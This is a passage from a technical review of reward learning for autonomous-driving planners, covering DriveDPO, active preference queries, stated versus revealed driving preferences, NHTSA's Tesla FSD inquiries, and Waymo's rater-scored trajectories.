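where the distance combines all points of the trajectory. Suppose one candidate matches the human exactly but scores only 0.2 because it passes too close to another car, and a second has a distance of 5 and scores 0.9. The first gets a value of 0.2 and the second 0.55, so the safer one is almost three times as probable. The exponential resembles the one in maximum-entropy IRL, but here engineers chose the weight of 0.1 and did not infer it from anyone's driving.

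An experiment with each signal alone shows what people and rules contribute. Higher values are better.

| Training signal | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trajectory only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| Rule score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |

The planner trained only on the rule score drove more aggressively than the one that also imitated human driving, and it got a lower rule score. One likely reason is that the rules barely distinguish between good candidates. A trajectory with a score of 0.9 gets 90% of the probability of a perfect one, and there may be hundreds of both. The human's trajectory indicates which of them suits the scene.

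The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method developed for language models, where the training data consist of a preferred and a rejected answer. In DriveDPO, the preferred trajectory is the one with the highest target probability among 1,024 that the planner proposes. The rejected one is the closest to the human's path among those with a NAVSIM score below 0.3. The loss for each pair is

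loss = −log σ(0.1 × (log-probability gain of the preferred trajectory − log-probability gain of the rejected one))

The gains are relative to a frozen copy of the planner, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the planner shifts probability from the rejected trajectory to the preferred one.

This stage raised the score from 88.8 to 90.0. Pairing the best candidate with the worst raised it only to 89.3, probably because such pairs are too easy. Baidu's comparisons with random trajectories have the same weakness. The better pairs teach the planner to distinguish between two human-looking trajectories when only one is safe.

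Nobody was asked to compare the trajectories, so the recorded path is the only information about human judgment in these preferences. If the NAVSIM formula ranks two safe lane changes differently from how passengers would, the labels repeat the error. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a predefined weighted composite that cannot capture every risk. Training and testing on the same score also makes a high result easier to achieve. DriveDPO successfully completed 30.6% of the routes on Bench2Drive, a simulated test in which the car's choices affect what happens next. That was a higher rate than the four planners it was compared with, but its comfort score was 26.8, compared with 43.6 for UniAD.

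*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) follows the same approach without needing pairs. It calculates its planner's reward from the logarithms of the NAVSIM parts and of a score for similarity to the human. The similarity score has a weight of 0.1, the collision and drivable-area parts have 0.5 each, and the combined score for progress, time to collision and comfort has 1. The researchers say they chose the small similarity weight to put safety before style.

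Chen and colleagues keep the quarter of the candidates most similar to the human's trajectory and label each one separately. A candidate is desirable if its reward is above −0.6 and undesirable if it is below −1.0. Those in between serve as a reference for how far training should shift the others. Fine-tuning raised the NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6. The candidates and similarity scores come from recorded human trajectories, while engineers set the safety rules, the weights and both thresholds. Because the method cannot train on datasets without a compatible simulator, Chen and colleagues want to replace the simulator's score in future work. They also want to test the planner among road users who react.

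## Learning a reward from pairwise questions about a simulated car

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, collected preferences from people, whereas the preferences in DriveDPO's training data come from a benchmark formula. A person watches two short simulated drives and says which is better. The algorithm uses the answer to revise its estimate of the person's reward weights and choose the next question. The researchers argue that people find some behavior, such as an aggressive maneuver, hard to demonstrate, and also struggle to put a number on how good a drive was.

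### Two drives through the same scene

In her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh describes the setup in detail. The simulator shows two cars on a road from above. Each question fixes where both cars start and how one of them moves, then offers two trajectories for the other, each five time steps long. The reward is a weighted sum of five features:

- closeness to the edges of the road
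- position within the lane
- squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit
- alignment of the car with the road
- closeness to the other car.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which drive is better, so the algorithm is limited to weight vectors with a length of at most 1. Before the first question, it assigns them equal probability.

### What one answer implies

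People sometimes choose the drive that is worse by their own standards, especially if the two are nearly as good as each other. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by making the chance of preferring a trajectory grow with its reward advantage:

P(A over C) = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of C))

If the rewards are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if A's reward is higher by 3. This is the maximum-entropy formula applied to only two trajectories, so Z has two terms and can be computed exactly.

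In the earlier example of the car behind the slow vehicle, suppose the algorithm considers only two hypotheses about a person's weights on closeness and delay. The weights are 2 and 1 under hypothesis 1, and 1 and 2 under hypothesis 2. Both hypotheses are equally likely at first. Under hypothesis 1, A has a reward of −1.2 and C has a reward of −1.9, so the person prefers A with a probability of 0.67. Under hypothesis 2, the rewards are −1.8 and −1.1, so the probability of preferring A is 0.33.

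Bayes' rule says how to update the beliefs:

new belief in a hypothesis ∝ old belief × probability of the answer under that hypothesis

If the person prefers A to C, the belief in hypothesis 1 becomes 0.5 × 0.67 / (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.33), or 0.67. Preferring A to B raises it only to 0.60, because the rewards of A and B are closer together and the answer is more likely to be a mistake. The belief would exceed 0.95 only after the person chose A over C five times in a row, or A over B eight times in a row. An opposite answer to the same question cancels one of these choices, so later answers can correct an occasional mistake.

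Five weights allow infinitely many hypotheses, so the algorithm works with a random sample of weightings, with more plausible ones drawn more often.

### Choosing the next question

Since some questions reveal more than others, Sadigh and colleagues let the algorithm choose which to ask, which is called active learning. It chooses them by volume removal. After each answer, the algorithm multiplies the belief in each hypothesis by the probability of that answer under that hypothesis. The volume removed is the amount by which the total belief falls before the algorithm rescales it to 1. Because the answer isn't known in advance, the algorithm scores each question by the answer that would remove less volume.

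The table applies this criterion to the two hypotheses above, along with information gain, an alternative measured in bits.

| Question | Belief in hypothesis 1 if the person picks the first | Volume removed, full formula | Volume removed, simplified formula | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| A or B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.028 |
| A or an identical copy of A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

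With the full Bradley-Terry probabilities, volume removal gives all three questions the same score, even the one whose answer is uninformative. Sadigh uses a simplified formula to speed up the calculation, and in this example it also fixes the problem. The algorithm leaves the belief in hypotheses that agree with the answer unchanged and multiplies the belief in the others by exp(−reward gap).

Information gain avoids the problem without a simplification:

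information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known

The first term favors questions whose answers the algorithm cannot predict, and the second penalizes questions that the person could answer only by guessing. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) recommends information gain for this reason, and warns that an algorithm that only minimizes its own uncertainty may ask questions that people find very hard.

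A choice between two trajectories can provide at most 1 bit of information. The question about A and C provides only 0.083 bits, because a person with these weights chooses the lower-reward trajectory a third of the time. If the weights were ten times as large, the person would hardly ever do so, and the same question would provide 0.99 bits.

The algorithm cannot detect some differences between people by asking only about A, B and C, however often it asks. Someone with weights of 2 on closeness and 1 on delay answers all these questions with the same probabilities as someone with weights of 11 and 10. To tell them apart, the algorithm needs a new trajectory, such as D, with a closeness of 0.1 and a delay of 0.95. A person prefers D to A only if closeness counts more than 1.5 times as much as delay, which is true of the first person but not the second.

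Sadigh's algorithm therefore creates each question from scratch, searching over the starting positions, the other car's movements and both trajectories. She proves that the algorithm, given three times as many questions as the best possible strategy, removes at least 95% as much volume. The proof doesn't account for errors from sampling the weights or from searches that miss the best question.

She tested the algorithm on a simulated user with known weights, and after 200 questions its estimate was close to those weights. The algorithm did better than a version that searched a fixed list of questions and one that compared the best drives under two randomly drawn plausible weightings. When the algorithms could pick feature values directly, without finding a drivable trajectory to produce them, creating new questions no longer helped, but choosing questions actively still did.

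This test measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, where 1 is a perfect match. Weights with high alignment can still produce different behavior. For example, weights of 1.1 and 1 have an alignment of 0.995 with weights of 1 and 1.1, but the first pair makes the car hang back and the second makes it squeeze past.

### Seventy questions for four weights

Sadigh also ran a study with real people. Each participant answered ten questions, which the algorithm used to adjust a starting estimate of their weights. Participants then rated drives based on their learned weights and on altered versions of those weights. They preferred the drives from the learned weights, but most participants' learned weights were very similar. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator. The starting estimate may also have contributed, since ten answers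 can change it only by a limited amount.

Longer sessions were impractical because the algorithm took 79.2 seconds on average to create each driving question. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduced this to about 5.5 seconds by choosing ten questions at a time. The ten most informative questions may be nearly identical, so their best method starts with the 200 most informative candidates. It finds the two most alike, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain.

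Choosing 70 questions in batches cuts the computing time from about an hour and a half to just over six minutes. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favors batches, because the batch method picks from drives sampled in advance. Batches waste some questions, since the algorithm can't use one answer to choose the next question within a batch.

They then asked ten people 150 questions each about a car with four features (staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions). About 70 questions were enough to produce driving that the researchers considered safe and sensible, in a scene where they fixed the speed and optimized only the steering. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) reports the same numbers of people and questions and the same result, so it probably describes the same experiment. It adds a method for selecting questions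 based on determinantal point processes, which are probability models that favor varied sets. In its tests, this method clearly outperformed both random questions and questions chosen one at a time.

Eight of the ten people had similar preferences. Of the other two, one preferred a collision to leaving the road, the same ranking that BC-SAC's penalties produced in the empty-verge example. The other mistook some collisions for near misses and thought they were acceptable for the sake of speed. The choice model treats this misjudgment as a preference, and if the person misjudges similar clips in the same way, more questions will reinforce the error.

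### Asking for the reason as well

A person who prefers A to C might care about closeness, or might have picked A by mistake. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) therefore also ask which feature was most responsible for the choice. They model the probability of naming a feature as rising exponentially with the feature's weight times the difference between the two trajectories on that feature.

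In the running example, A and C differ by 0.7 on both features. Under hypothesis 1, closeness accounts for 1.4 points of difference and delay for 0.7, so the person names closeness with probability 0.67. Under hypothesis 2, the probability is 0.33. If the person prefers A and names closeness, the belief in hypothesis 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.80. The preference alone would raise it to 0.67.

Basu and colleagues tested this with ten students and a reward with seven features. Each student answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with the extra question, which they could skip. The algorithm learned one reward from each set, and the students compared the resulting drives in ten test scenes. They chose the drive learned with the extra question 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on how much they would like to ride in the car.

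Each richer question asks for two answers, so part of this advantage comes from collecting more information. But in a pilot study, people also compared drives more consistently when they were asked a feature question. The researchers multiplied the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a coefficient for how reliably people answer, and estimated it at 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for those with a feature question. With a reward gap of 0.7, people would choose the better drive 75% of the time in plain comparisons and 98% of the time in those with a feature question. One possible reason is that the algorithm picked pairs that differed in only a few features, so that people could name one, and such pairs are also easier to compare.

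In simulation, the algorithm learned more when users could skip feature questions they were unsure about. When Basu and colleagues made the algorithm's model of the user more accurate by including this skipping, the algorithm learned much less, which surprised them. Feature questions also require features that people can understand, and people may not understand a neural network's features.

### Questions built from plausible rewards

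Basu and colleagues show only drives that are the best possible under some plausible reward function, because a choice between two absurd drives reveals little about how a person wants to travel. They generated reward functions at random and rejected those that, for example, encouraged crashing. The remaining 19 form 171 pairs, which across 40 scenes gave a pool of about 7,000 questions. The approach avoids the overly easy comparisons that weaken Baidu's method.

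But this pool can never include some reasonable drives. Behind the slow vehicle, a pool built this way with positive weights would contain A and C but not B, because no positive weights give B alone the highest reward. A person who likes B most could never say so. The algorithm would record choices between A and C, and the answers would not show that the reward needs a different form.

Rejecting rewards that encourage crashes should also make crashes rare in the questions. The answers then contain little information about how heavily a collision should count, as with Huang and colleagues' crash-free recordings. Sadigh sees an advantage of generated questions in such cases, because they can present a choice between two bad outcomes, and such choices are very rare in recorded driving.

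Including a person's own drive in the questions can widen the choice. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of its method, DemPref, in which the person ranks their demonstration alongside two generated trajectories. The top-ranked trajectory carries over to the next question, so if someone demonstrates B, it remains an option until they prefer another trajectory.

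### Is comparing easier than demonstrating?

Palan and colleagues use both demonstrations and comparisons. They describe a comparison as more accurate but less informative than a demonstration, because it relates one trajectory to only one other. Their method, DemPref, therefore starts with a demonstration to narrow down the weights and then asks comparison questions to refine them. The first step sets a prior in which the probability of each weighting rises exponentially with the reward it assigns to the demonstration. This prior leaves out the partition function Z, so it is only a rough starting point.

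In the driving simulator, one demonstration followed by 10 questions gave as good an estimate of the reward as 30 questions without a demonstration. Using three demonstrations instead of one improved the estimate only during the first 10 questions. Simulated users provided all the demonstrations and answers, and they followed the model the algorithm assumed, so the threefold reduction in questions may not hold for real drivers.

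In the study with real people, 15 participants used a keyboard to steer a robot arm to a goal without hitting an obstacle. They trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. Most preferred the result of training with questions and would rather use that method again. In several cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations had learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that it did not reach for the goal when the obstacle was closer than in training.

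But the participants did not rate the second method as significantly easier (p = 0.297), even though many had struggled to steer the arm. Several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question, which faster computation could fix. One also found it hard to tell what the arm movements were supposed to show.

The argument that comparisons are easier than demonstrations is weaker still for driving, because most adults can drive a car but few can steer a robot arm from a keyboard. Abbeel and Ng needed only two minutes of simulated driving for each style. Drivers on the road also produce demonstrations without any extra effort, whereas someone has to sit down and answer 70 questions. None of these studies tested both methods on the same people to see which took less effort or gave better weights.

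A stronger reason to use comparisons is that they measure how a person wants the car to drive, which may be more defensively than that person drives. They also let people judge dangerous maneuvers that nobody should demonstrate on a road.

### A few weights for one person

These studies learned between four and seven weights in a simple simulator, usually with one other car. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) is based on the hypothesis that the usual hand-written features are enough for reasonable driving but cannot distinguish one person's style from another's, which would explain why Sadigh's participants ended up with such similar weights. It uses the same simulator but adds one feature, which is computed by a small neural network with 100 hidden units and is also learned from the comparisons. According to the paper, this single feature captured many aspects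 of driving. Nobody can name it as the reason for a choice, however, which is a drawback for the feature questions described above.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) drops a different assumption, that a person's weights stay the same. Its algorithm learns several sets of weights on five features and how the preferred set changes with the situation. Each question then has two parts, and the algorithm picks it from 10,000 randomly generated candidates.

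Good questions are harder to find in more realistic tasks. In *CRED*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) say that existing methods struggle to explore the possible trajectories and often miss informative questions when tasks are long. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) uses a crowded simulated highway, but gives the car only five actions (change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing) and takes the answers from a simulated expert.

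Even many answers may not make a reward accurate enough for safety. In another part of her thesis, Sadigh used 100 comparisons to estimate a bound of 0.1 on the error in a reward function that an automated car used to predict a human driver. In a simulated lane change, the cars avoided a collision as long as the error stayed below 0.11, so the reward was just accurate enough. At an intersection, an error of 0.025 was already too large.

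As it stands, this method is far from able to train networks like Motional's, because DriveIRL's scorer has about 88,700 parameters and 150 choices between two trajectories supply at most 150 bits of information. Bıyık and Sadigh point out that many people could answer a batch of questions in parallel if the reward doesn't have to be personal. The learned weights would then be a compromise among everyone who answered, including the people who accepted collisions.

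## How people drive and how they say they want to be driven

The way people drive in recordings can differ from what they say they prefer in preference queries, where they judge drives they watch. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this by letting people ride in a simulated car that sometimes, without their knowledge, drove exactly as they had. Participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, but believed they were choosing their own. Earlier work on learning a user's style had assumed that people want a car to match their own style, whether aggressive or defensive.

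### Fifteen students and four styles

The participants were 15 students, most aged 18 to 24, with an average of five and a half years of driving experience. Each used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a 9.6-mile route shown on a classroom projection screen. In a later session, they sat as passengers while the car performed four tasks from that route in four styles: their own, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had demonstrated.

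In a pilot, some people recognized their own driving from the simulator's quirks, such as its oversensitive steering, so the researchers changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed the steering. After each task, participants rated every ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also gave each ride a defensiveness score, which averages features such as the gap to the car ahead, how early the car brakes for an intersection and how fast it turns.

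Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Across all tasks, the rides participants preferred were significantly more defensive than their own driving (p = 0.012). But this test treats about 60 choices from only 15 people as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks: changing lanes around a slow car while another approached quickly in the next lane, and turning left at a traffic light. When the car ahead slowed down and forced a lane change, participants on average preferred more aggressive driving than their own. Several had driven even more cautiously than the defensive car but preferred that car. One participant did not recognize their own drive and remarked that it left more room than they would have.

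Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own style. Random guesses among four styles would be wrong about 75% of the time, so participants had some knowledge of their own driving style, but it was limited.

Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But participants may instead have liked a ride first and then assumed it resembled their own driving. They gave both ratings in the same interview, so the study cannot separate these explanations. Either way, a reward inferred from their recorded driving would not have produced the ride many of them chose.

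The study doesn't show how much more defensive the car should be, because participants could choose only from the styles on offer. The simulator also didn't move, which may have made speed harder to judge.

Other evidence on passengers is less direct. Basu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people preferred lower speeds when someone else was in control. The University of Michigan's *What humans want in an automated vehicle* describes a study in which riders felt least safe when they scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability but the car scored lower. This suggests that riders prefer a considerate car, but the study did not compare how people drive with the ride they want.

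Passengers may also find a car too cautious. Motional's test team, though not ordinary passengers, reported slow driving more often with the safety filter on.

### Arguments for copying drivers and for asking passengers

Economists call the preferences that explain people's actual choices revealed preferences, and those that people report stated preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the former. The argument for it has three premises:

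1. Drivers face real consequences. Following closely can end in a crash, and hanging back costs time.
2. People who repeatedly make choices with real consequences usually choose what they want.
3. A car should drive the way its user wants.

If all three hold, the planner should maximize the reward that best explains the user's driving. Driving data are also plentiful. Baidu had more than 1,000 hours of recordings, while Bıyık and Sadigh collected 1,500 answers from ten people.

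Premise 2 is the weakest. People's choices reliably show what they want only if they notice the consequences and can adjust, and crashes are too rare for that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving. A driver who doubles that risk would still expect to drive 500,000 hours before a fatal accident, and someone who drives an hour a day for 60 years covers only about 22,000. Drivers who follow closely notice the time they save on every trip but almost never notice the added risk. Haste and inattention also distort the recordings.

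The Basu study raises a different problem. Even if people's driving reveals exactly what they want at the wheel, they may want something else as passengers. Unlike the driver, a passenger doesn't know when the car is about to brake and has to trust that it will.

The argument for asking people instead also has three premises:

1. Someone comparing two rides can think about the choice without being late or distracted.
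2. They can judge the rides from the passenger's seat, which is where an automated car will put them.
3. If a considered judgment conflicts with a habit, the judgment is the better guide to what the person wants.

The main objection is to premise 3. A person in an experiment doesn't lose any time by saying they prefer the cautious ride. The longer rides in the Basu study took about four minutes, and a passenger may feel differently about the same style on a daily commute of 40 minutes.

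One way to meet both objections is to let passengers choose a driving style on real trips and record whether they keep it for several weeks. Their choices would then affect how long their trips take, and they would be choosing as passengers. They still would not learn much about crash risk from experience.

### Stated preferences about unavoidable crashes

Answers to hypothetical questions are hardest to rely on for emergencies, because researchers cannot put people through real ones. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for 200 scenarios in which braking cannot prevent a collision. The policy can keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. They asked human raters which of two trajectories was more ethical, fitted a reward model to the answers, and trained the policy mainly on that model's rewards.

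In 42.5% of test scenarios, the policy chose the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. When it was trained on a hand-written reward instead of human feedback, the figure peaked at 90.3%. The paper attributes the gap to the raters, who preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to swerving into fewer people.

The experiment had only two human raters, both from a college population, and Mbrice and colleagues do not claim that the finding applies to anyone else. Part of the gap may also come from training. The policy did not swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios, although that was the correct action in half of them, and a preference for self-sacrifice does not obviously explain why a car would avoid one side of the road. The experiment therefore shows that a learned reward can depart from a written rule, but it does not show how most people would want a car to behave.

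### What people outside the car would choose

None of the preference studies described so far asked pedestrians, cyclists or other drivers how the car should behave. They have different interests from the passenger. In the example of the slow vehicle, suppose three people care about the outcome:

| Person | Closeness weight | Delay weight | Preferred trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger in a hurry | 1 | 2 | C squeezes past |
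| Driver of the slow vehicle | 1 | 0 | A keeps its distance |
| Driver waiting behind the automated car | 0 | 1 | C squeezes past |

Their weights add up to 2 for closeness and 3 for delay, so the car squeezes past. If the slow vehicle is a bicycle and engineers count the cyclist's interest three times because the cyclist could die, the total for closeness rises to 4 while delay stays at 3, and the car keeps its distance. Engineers can't determine how much each person should count from recordings or passengers' answers.

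Recorded driving reflects some regard for others, because drivers yield to pedestrians out of courtesy, fear of fines or fear of hurting someone. A passenger who is asked only about comfort may not mention these reasons. But drivers also impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and a reward that explains their driving includes their willingness to do so.

Asking everyone how the car should behave in general might not produce a stable answer either. Mbrice and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, which found that people favor minimizing total harm in the abstract but resist it when they or their families would be at risk. Preference queries could at least show the same drive from the curb and from a bicycle, so people judge it from more than one position.

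### Which violations come from human drivers?

A planner that always chooses the trajectory with the highest learned reward can make a common bad habit more frequent than it was in the recordings, while removing rare lapses. Suppose 90 of 100 drivers roll through a stop sign at an empty crossing and ten stop. If these are the only two candidate trajectories, maximum-entropy IRL makes the reward for rolling through higher by log 9, or about 2.2, so the planner rolls through every time. If only ten drivers had rolled through, the planner would always stop.

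Expert drivers have habits too, such as the close following in some of Motional's clips.

It is harder to prove that a car on the road learned a particular habit from human drivers. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision, is an obvious candidate because Tesla trains it on recorded human driving. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into FSD's traffic violations. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries. Most reports describe cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes.

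Human drivers do both, but it is not clear from the details that the cars copied them. In some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely before driving into the intersection. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A habit learned from drivers would presumably appear at many intersections, so it seems more likely that the cars had trouble recognizing that particular signal.

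Tesla's answers to the regulator could help separate these causes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks, for each crash, how FSD classified the signals and lane markings, whether it was right, and what it planned to do. If FSD recognized a red light and still planned to drive through it, the fault lies in planning. If it misread the red light as green, even a perfect reward would not have helped.

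Tesla has been slow to answer. In January 2026, it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Electrek (2026) reported a second extension in February, which moved the deadline for crash data to March 9, and NHTSA granted another on March 20. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned the inquiry in October 2026 but reported no outcome, so the inquiry appears to still be a preliminary evaluation, the agency's first stage. A separate FSD inquiry, about poor visibility, advanced to an engineering analysis in 2026, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes.

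Speeding looks more like a human habit, but a self-driving car may also speed because it is using the wrong limit. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* reports on tests by the Belgian mobility organization johanna.be. FSD exceeded the limit in 55% of the cases tested in 30 km/h zones, averaging 44 km/h. But in 90% of those zones, the car's screen showed a limit of 50, sometimes just after the system had correctly read a sign for 30.

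FSD also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on Belgian cycle streets, where this is illegal. If it learned this from human drivers, those drivers may have been driving lawfully in a country without that rule.

Engineers can also program violations deliberately. In 2022, Tesla recalled cars in the United States because engineers had programmed the software to let them roll through stop signs. FSD's "speed offset" feature is also a design decision, and Jalopnik says the European Transport Safety Council considers it incompatible with UN and EU rules.

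In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. The agency has until around January 21, 2027, to decide whether to investigate, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026). Videos of a speeding car cannot show whether it misread the limit, followed a programmed setting or copied human drivers.

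### Choosing drivers and discarding drives

The simplest remedy for drivers' bad habits is to record better drivers, and Motional, Baidu and Waymo all used expert driving. The company's idea of an expert then becomes part of the reward, and that idea may cover only some of what matters. If a company selects drivers who rarely brake hard, they will probably keep their distance but may still roll through stop signs. Selecting drivers whose style passengers like would replace the company's standard with the passengers', which has the weaknesses of stated preferences.

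Filtering keeps the drivers but removes individual drives that break a rule. The standard then comes from traffic law or an engineer's definition of safety. In the stop-sign example, more than 80 of the 90 rolling drives must be removed before stopping becomes the more common choice. The remaining drives may also be unusual. If most of the ten drivers who stopped did so because someone was crossing, the algorithm may learn to stop for pedestrians and ignore the sign. When a rule is this clear, putting it directly into the planner is easier.

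The effect of filtering also depends on what happens to the rejected trajectories. Take the driver who chose A six times, B three times and C once. In this example, closeness and delay always add up to 1, so only the difference between their weights affects the probabilities. Maximum-entropy IRL gives the following results:

| What the engineer removes | Closeness weight minus delay weight |
|---|---|
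| Nothing | 2.3 |
| C from the demonstrations | 3.2 |
| C from the demonstrations and the candidates | 1.7 |

If C remains a candidate, the algorithm treats squeezing past as an option the driver never took, and so learns a large penalty for closeness. If filtering removes C from the candidates too, the algorithm can learn only from the driver's choices between A and B, and the driver chose B a third of the time. The learned reward is then less cautious than it would be without filtering. As with Wu and colleagues' collision-free sampler, such weights suit only a planner that always excludes C.

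Filtering can still be worthwhile, as Motional found when collisions rose after it admitted possibly unsafe demonstrations.

### Learning from ranked and failed drives

Ranking keeps the bad drives as examples of worse driving. A person puts recorded drives in order, and the algorithm fits a reward with the Bradley-Terry model, as it does with preference queries. The number of times a driver did something no longer matters. If a person ranks a slower drive that kept its distance above one that squeezed past, the algorithm learns to penalize closeness more than delay, even if the driver squeezed past nine times out of ten.

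A reward learned this way can also lead to better driving than any of the recordings. For example, a planner might generate trajectory D from the previous section, which keeps more distance than A and is better only if closeness counts more than 1.5 times as much as delay. Ranking A over B over C only implies that closeness counts more than delay, so it doesn't show whether D's extra distance is worth the added delay. What counts as better also depends on the source of the ranking, and passengers, safety engineers and a benchmark formula like the one in DriveDPO may all produce different rankings.

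Failed drives can teach the algorithm what to avoid. An engineer can reverse the usual maximum-entropy learning step, so that the weights change by the demonstrated features minus the expected ones. With both weights at 1, the model expects a closeness of 0.567 and a delay of 0.433. If C, with 0.9 and 0.1, is a failure, a step of size 1 gives

new closeness weight = 1 + (0.9 − 0.567) = 1.333

new delay weight = 1 + (0.1 − 0.433) = 0.667

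The closeness weight correctly rises. But the delay weight falls, because the algorithm has no information about which property made C a failure, so it also penalizes C's short delay. After many such steps, delay might no longer affect how the car drives. Labels for the exact moment or feature that went wrong would reduce this problem but require more work from the labeler.

The outside standard here is the definition of failure. It is hardly controversial for Wulfmeier and colleagues' artificial collisions, since anyone would call a path through an obstacle bad. Takeovers by safety drivers are more plentiful, but it is less clear which ones count as failures. Simulations of Motional's road tests showed that many takeovers had not been necessary to prevent a collision, so an algorithm that treated every takeover as a failure would also learn to avoid whatever made the safety drivers nervous.

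## Whether human raters can judge collision risk from driving clips

Driving can look more dangerous than it is, as when safety drivers take over although no collision was coming. It can also look safer, and a reward learned from people's scores picks up both errors. Waymo has collected such scores for rare road situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset, which is used to test planners that turn camera images directly into a trajectory, known as end-to-end planners.

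### Ten points, minus deductions

The dataset contains 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each. They show situations such as a flock of birds on the road, a cyclist losing control or a scooter falling over in front of the car. Such scenes made up only about 0.03% of the 6.4 million miles of driving logs the team searched.

Xu and colleagues argue that two common measures work badly here. Scoring a trajectory by its distance from the recorded drive assumes that only the recorded one is right. The NAVSIM score requires the annotated position of everything the car might hit, which is impractical for a flock of birds, and it heavily penalizes a car that leaves the road to avoid an accident. A person can look at the scene and accept that the car put a wheel on the verge.

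The scoring works as follows:

1. Raters watch the recording and pick the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the problem is visible and the car has started to react.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 five-second trajectories from that moment, and software reduces them to a varied set of usually fewer than 12.
3. Raters select three of these. At least one has to be appropriate, and the other two should represent different behavior.
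4. They score each of the three from 0 to 10.

Every trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They may deduct more if a trajectory has several faults. A near miss with no other fault therefore scores 8, the same as a trajectory that brakes unnecessarily and drives inefficiently. Xu and colleagues regard 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory, so the near miss would count as safe and feasible. The raters' scores thus include a small hand-written reward function with weights of 2 and 1.

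Raters scored three trajectories in each of 479 validation scenes and 1,505 test scenes, for a total of 5,952 trajectories. Waymo has published the validation scores. The paper does not report how many raters took part, whether several people scored the same scene, or how often raters agreed.

### From three scores to a score for any trajectory

A planner rarely proposes exactly one of the three rated trajectories. The rater feedback score therefore compares the planner's position after 3 and 5 seconds with the positions on the rated ones. For a car that starts at 11 m/s or faster, the planned position may differ by up to 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways after 3 seconds, and by 7.2 and 1.8 metres after 5 seconds. The limits shrink at lower speeds, down to half these values. Each rated trajectory then gives

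value = rater's score × 0.1^excess

The excess is 0 within the limits. Outside them, it is how far the larger error exceeds its limit, as a fraction of that limit. A planner that exceeds a limit by 40% when compared with a trajectory rated 10 gets 10 × 0.1^0.4, or about 4. The formula takes the highest of the three values, averages the results for 3 and 5 seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

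These limits are wide compared with the margins that separate a safe trajectory from a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 11 m/s towards a stationary queue 32.5 metres ahead. Raters give 10 points to a trajectory that brakes at 2.2 m/s² and stops 5 metres short of the queue. A planner that brakes at 1.65 m/s² would hit the last car at about 13 km/h. It would still get 10 points, because its planned position is within the limits, at 2.5 metres ahead of the rated trajectory after 3 seconds and 6.9 metres ahead after 5 seconds.

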